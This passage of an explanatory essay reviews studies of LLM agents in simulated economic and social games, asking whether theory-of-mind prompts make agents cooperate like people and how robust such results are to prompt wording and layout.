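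Liu and colleagues also check when an effect begins. In a simulation of how cooperation spreads, some rules changed contributions in the first period, before agents had seen what their partners did, so those changes cannot have come from agents copying one another. An equivalent check for the trust game is whether the theory-of-mind prompt makes Choosers send more even when they know nothing about the Signaller's past. If it does, part of its effect is a general increase in generosity.

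### Gossip and exclusion

The other experiment that Cross and colleagues simulated comes from a 2014 study by Matthew Feinberg and colleagues. In each round, four players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put in a common fund. The experimenter doubles the fund and divides it equally, so a player's earnings are:

earnings = 10 − own contribution + (2 × total contributions) ÷ 4

Each point a player contributes returns only half a point to that player. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 20. If one keeps everything while the others contribute everything, that player gets 25 and the others get 15. Each player therefore does better by keeping the points, even though everyone is better off when all contribute.

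Players meet new partners every round. In the basic game, they know nothing about them. In the gossip condition, a player can send an anonymous note about a current partner to the people that partner will meet next. In the last condition, players can also vote before a round to exclude someone, and anyone who receives at least two votes sits out and earns nothing. Cross and colleagues ran five simulations of 24 agents, with six rounds per condition, and looked for six effects from the human study:

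| Effect in people | Agents with personas and theory of mind | With a strategic component as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip raises contributions | Yes | Yes |
| Gossip with exclusion raises contributions above the basic game | Yes | Yes |
| Exclusion adds to the effect of gossip | No | Yes |
| Contributions rise over time with exclusion | Yes | Yes |
| Contributions fall over time with gossip alone | No, they rose | No, they stayed flat |
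| Contributions fall over time in the basic game | No | Yes |

The strategic component prompts an agent to think about maximising its long-term earnings. The researchers also tried a component that prompts the agent to consider how it feels. Agents with this component contributed more under gossip alone than when they could also exclude others, the opposite of the human result. Cross and colleagues report that versions without personas or without theory of mind did not reproduce key patterns, but they give no figures for these versions, so it is hard to tell which effects depended on theory of mind.

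They also used the same human results to choose the components and to judge the finished agents. Trying several versions and keeping the one that fits best produces a good fit partly by selection. They did check that agents with the strategic component still reproduced the results of the punishment game, which offers some protection. But GPT-4o may have learned about both studies in training, since both appeared years before it did. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, argues that LLMs predict experimental results by interpolating from patterns in their training text, which works best for widely discussed and documented behaviour. A better test is to predict a result that no one has collected yet.

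### Two untested predictions

Cross and colleagues make two such predictions and leave testing them with people to later experiments. One concerns the punishment game, where 64.8 per cent of Signallers punished the Helper when they knew that the Chooser would learn of their decision, compared with 48.9 per cent when they knew that it would stay private.

The researchers attribute the drop of 16 percentage points in private to concern for reputation, and the punishment that remains to a genuine moral motive. This interpretation goes beyond what the simulation can show. The basic GPT-4o agent punished every time, so the LLM seems to favour punishment unless a persona gives it a reason not to. The private rate therefore depends partly on which forty personas an LLM happened to write. The gap between the public and private rates is more informative, because the same personas appear in both conditions.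 But earlier research had already found that people behave more generously when others can see them, so predicting the size of the drop correctly would be more impressive than predicting that punishment drops.

The other prediction is that a discussion before each round of the common-fund game will increase contributions, even where players can already gossip and exclude one another. In the simulation, average contributions rose by about 7 per cent, with the clearest gain in the first round. People often cooperate more after talking. But LLM agents can be unusually agreeable, as Isabella was when other agents suggested changes to her party, so they may stick to what they agreed in a discussion more than people would, since people can promise to contribute and then keep their points.

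### Predicting the other player first

A simpler way to make an agent consider its partner is to ask it what the partner will do next. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, using a game called the Battle of the Sexes. Two players each choose football or ballet, and they score only if their choices match. Football gives one player 10 points and the other 7, and ballet gives the reverse. People who play repeatedly often alternate between the two.

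GPT-4 did not take turns when its partner was a program that alternated between the two options. It chose its own favourite every time, so they matched in only half of the rounds. Over two rounds, GPT-4 earned 10 points and its partner 7, whereas taking turns would have given each of them 17. Yet when asked what its partner would do, GPT-4 answered correctly from the fifth round on, and from the third when it was observing someone else's game. When Akata and colleagues had it make this prediction before choosing, it began to take turns in the fifth round.

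They then had 195 people play ten rounds of this game and ten of the prisoner's dilemma, some against ordinary GPT-4 and others against the version that predicted first. In the Battle of the Sexes, people who faced the predicting version matched its choice more often and scored higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, they reached mutual cooperation slightly more often, but their scores were not detectably different. People who faced the predicting version were also more likely to believe they had played against a person.

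This is useful evidence because the partners were real people, but it doesn't show much about theory of mind. GPT-4 only had to predict a move, and a record of past moves is enough for that, as it is in rock, paper, scissors.

Another result from Akata and colleagues comes closer to testing whether intentions matter. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that had betrayed it once, even if the partner always cooperated afterward. When the researchers added a note to the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again. The partner's moves were the same, but GPT-4 now had a different explanation for the betrayal. The note might also have worked simply as a hint to forgive. A researcher could check this by adding the same note to games in which the partner announces that the betrayal was deliberate.

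The benefit of such prompts probably depends on the LLM. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), agents also played the Battle of the Sexes repeatedly. By the end, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to coordinate. A prompt that helps an LLM like Llama may add nothing to one that already coordinates.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

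In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), ten agents work as a group without communicating. Each chooses a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. No agent knows the size of the group or what the others chose. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Suppose the target is 163 and all ten agents search by halving the remaining range. They each choose 25, for a total of 250, which is too high. They go down to 12 (120, too low), up to 18 (180, too high), and then to 15 and 16, which are still too low. At 17, the total is 170, which is too high. There is no whole number between 16 and 17, so the group will never succeed if its members all behave alike. The total would be 163 if three agents chose 17 and the other seven chose 16.

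Riedl tested three sets of instructions on 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents each. The first set contained only instructions for the halving strategy, the second added personas, and the third added personas and a theory-of-mind prompt. This prompt told agents to think about what others might guess and what roles others might be playing, and to adjust their own guess to "complement the group".

The theory-of-mind prompt changed how the groups behaved. Riedl measured coordination partly by the mutual information between three agents' current guesses and the group's next error:

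I₃ = I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ; V′)

Here the three *X*s are the agents' guesses, relative to an equal share of the target, and *V′* is how far the group's total will be from the target in the next round. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, so it is zero if the guesses don't help predict the next error. After a correction for chance, it was about zero for the groups with plain instructions or only personas, and clearly positive for those with the theory-of-mind prompt. More of the groups with this prompt also had agents that consistently guessed higher or lower than others, or changed their guesses at different rates.

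However, the success rate did not differ significantly between the conditions. Riedl also estimated whether the prompt improved performance indirectly, by increasing the information that agents provide jointly but not separately. The estimated gain was 3.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly zero to 7). On one measure of this joint information, fewer groups reached significance with the prompt (18 per cent) than with plain instructions (37 per cent) or personas alone (44 per cent). *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) interprets the prompt as steering the agents out of chaos and into stable collective behaviour. This may describe the pattern of guesses fairly, but a stable group can still fail to find the number.

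Four other LLMs gave mixed results. These are the percentages of groups that found the target:

| LLM | Plain instructions | Personas | Personas and theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 | 51 | 71 | 58 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because both versions have personas. The theory-of-mind prompt made little difference to Llama 70B and Gemini, and Llama 8B and Qwen3 did worse with it. With about 100 groups per condition, even Qwen3's 13-point drop is only borderline statistically significant. Someone who compared the prompt only with plain instructions would credit theory of mind with gains that the personas alone could have produced.

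Qwen3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, often got stuck in a loop because the feedback made sense only if the others had changed their guesses, and it couldn't see those guesses. In one case it wrote that it should choose 9 if the others chose 8, then that it did not know what they would choose. Sometimes it got out of the loop by treating the others' guesses as constant. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat the last guess after re-evaluating it more than once. In a simulated town, agents that think about one another without enough information could get stuck in the same way.

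The prompt also has a confound like the one in the trust game, because telling agents to complement the group comes close to telling them how to solve the task. A useful control would let agents differ without thinking about each other. In the example, if each agent tossed a coin every round to choose between 16 and 17, exactly three would choose 17 about 12 per cent of the time, and the group would more likely than not succeed within six rounds. A theory-of-mind prompt should outperform this control before anyone credits it with solving the problem.

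### The same persona in a different layout

All of these experiments add text to a prompt and attribute the change in behaviour to what the text means. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which behaviour changed even though the meaning stayed the same. Two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a persona describing someone who thinks strategically and wants to maximise their payoff. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a descriptive bulleted list and a table.

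When both agents ran on GPT-5.2, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher using GPT-5.2 could therefore report that strategic agents learn to cooperate or that they don't, depending on whether they used the paragraph or the list.

The same team's fuller study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), puts the fall for GPT-5.2 at 75.2 points, from 98.2 to 23.0 per cent. DeepSeek's largest gap between any two layouts was 7.7 points. Against opponents that followed fixed rules, switching from paragraph to list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the effect was almost three times as large. This makes sense, since an agent that betrays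 its partner gives the partner a reason to betray it in the next round. With DeepSeek, however, the effect was smaller when two agents played each other than when one played against fixed rules.

A theory-of-mind prompt could also have a much larger or smaller effect in a society than in a single decision. The 22 per cent increase in Cross and colleagues' trust game comes from Choosers who each make one decision about a partner, so the increase may not be the same in a village where people lend, repay and gossip for months.

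Simulations with similar averages can also differ in who interacts with whom. Ye and colleagues simulated a social network of 100 agents and gave them personas written either as a list or as prose. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action, such as a reply or a repost, in 99.7 per cent of comparisons, but directed it at the same target in only 55.1 per cent. With prose personas, they interacted more often with agents who disagreed with them, and the network ended up less divided by opinion. This difference matters for studies of reputation, where the results depend on whom each agent chooses to trust or avoid.

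These results do not mean that every finding from an LLM simulation depends on how the prompt is formatted. Changing how the prompt presented the history of the game had much smaller effects, at most 6.2 points for GPT-5.2. Akata and colleagues varied the order and names of the options, the units of reward and the cover story, and GPT-4 still failed to take turns. Those checks support their account of how GPT-4 plays without help, but they do not show that asking it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own would work equally well under every variation.

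Ye and colleagues propose that a simulation needs modest checks if it only suggests a hypothesis, more if it claims to explain why something happens, and the most if it guides policy. Cross and colleagues call theory of mind "essential" for reproducing the effect of punishment, which is a claim about why that effect happens, and they tested it with one LLM. To support the claim, they would need to show that the effect of the theory-of-mind component persists when the LLM, wording and layout change, and that another component could not replace it.

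Ye and colleagues acknowledge that all research methods, including surveys and experiments with people, are sensitive to such choices, but point out that other fields have developed routine ways to check for this sensitivity. Since nobody can test every variation, they recommend starting with the ones most likely to affect the claim. For a theory-of-mind component, these would include rewording the question and moving it to another part of the prompt, both of which are easy to do.

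### Better coordination and greater likeness to people

Even a robust improvement in coordination might make a simulation less realistic. In the basic common-fund game, people contribute less as the rounds go by, but the experiment's agents with personas and theory of mind did not. Their contributions began to fall as people's do only when Cross and colleagues prompted them to think about their own earnings.

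An invented example shows how a simulation can reproduce every effect a researcher looks for while moving further from the data. Suppose these are average contributions out of 10:

| | Basic game | Gossip | Gossip with exclusion | Average distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 5 | 7 | |
| Agents without theory of mind | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Agents with theory of mind | 7 | 8 | 9 | 2.67 |

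The agents with theory of mind contribute more in every condition, and their contributions rank the three conditions in the right order. The agents without it show no benefit from gossip alone, but their contributions are much closer to what people give. A researcher who wants to know whether gossip helps at all might therefore prefer the agents with theory of mind, while a council that wants to know how much money a scheme will raise would do better with the agents without it. Cross and colleagues mostly tested whether effects went in the right direction, so their results cannot show how closely the agents' numbers matched people's.

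Matching people's average behaviour is not enough either. Madden cites evidence that LLMs' answers vary less than people's, so a simulation can get the average right while leaving out the unusual people who may start a bank run or ruin a common fund. In the punishment game, a rate of 65 per cent could mean that some personas always punish and the rest never do, or that all of them punish about two times in three. Researchers could find out which by running each persona many times. They could then ask people to play more than once and see which pattern is closer to people's behaviour.

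Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, come closer to the comparison that is needed, although their agents have no theory-of-mind component. They measured the error in simulated behaviour against real records, such as the movements of 159 people in Beijing over a week. Removing the motivation, planning or learning component made the error 1.5 to 3.2 times as large.

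Their planning component includes something close to a belief about other people's minds. It scores each possible action *a* as follows:

intention(a) = w₁ × attitude(a) + w₂ × social approval(a) + w₃ × feasibility(a)

The weights, *w*, determine how much each consideration counts. Social approval is the agent's estimate of what others would think of the action. The ablation removed the whole planning component, so it does not show what this estimate contributed. Setting only the social approval weight, w₂, to zero would be a small test of whether agents that consider other people's opinions behave more like people.

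Researchers could test Cross and colleagues' agents in a similar way. Before collecting any data from people, they would record, as predictions, what the agents do in the private punishment game and in the game with discussion. One version of the agents would have the theory-of-mind component, and the other would have a component that only draws attention to past behaviour. Madden recommends registering such comparisons in advance, so that nobody can adjust the prompts after seeing the human results. If the version with theory of mind came closer to how much people punish and contribute, and to how much they differ from one another, that would be good evidence that theory of mind makes these societies more realistic. If the two versions came equally close, a reminder of what the partner did would be enough for these games.
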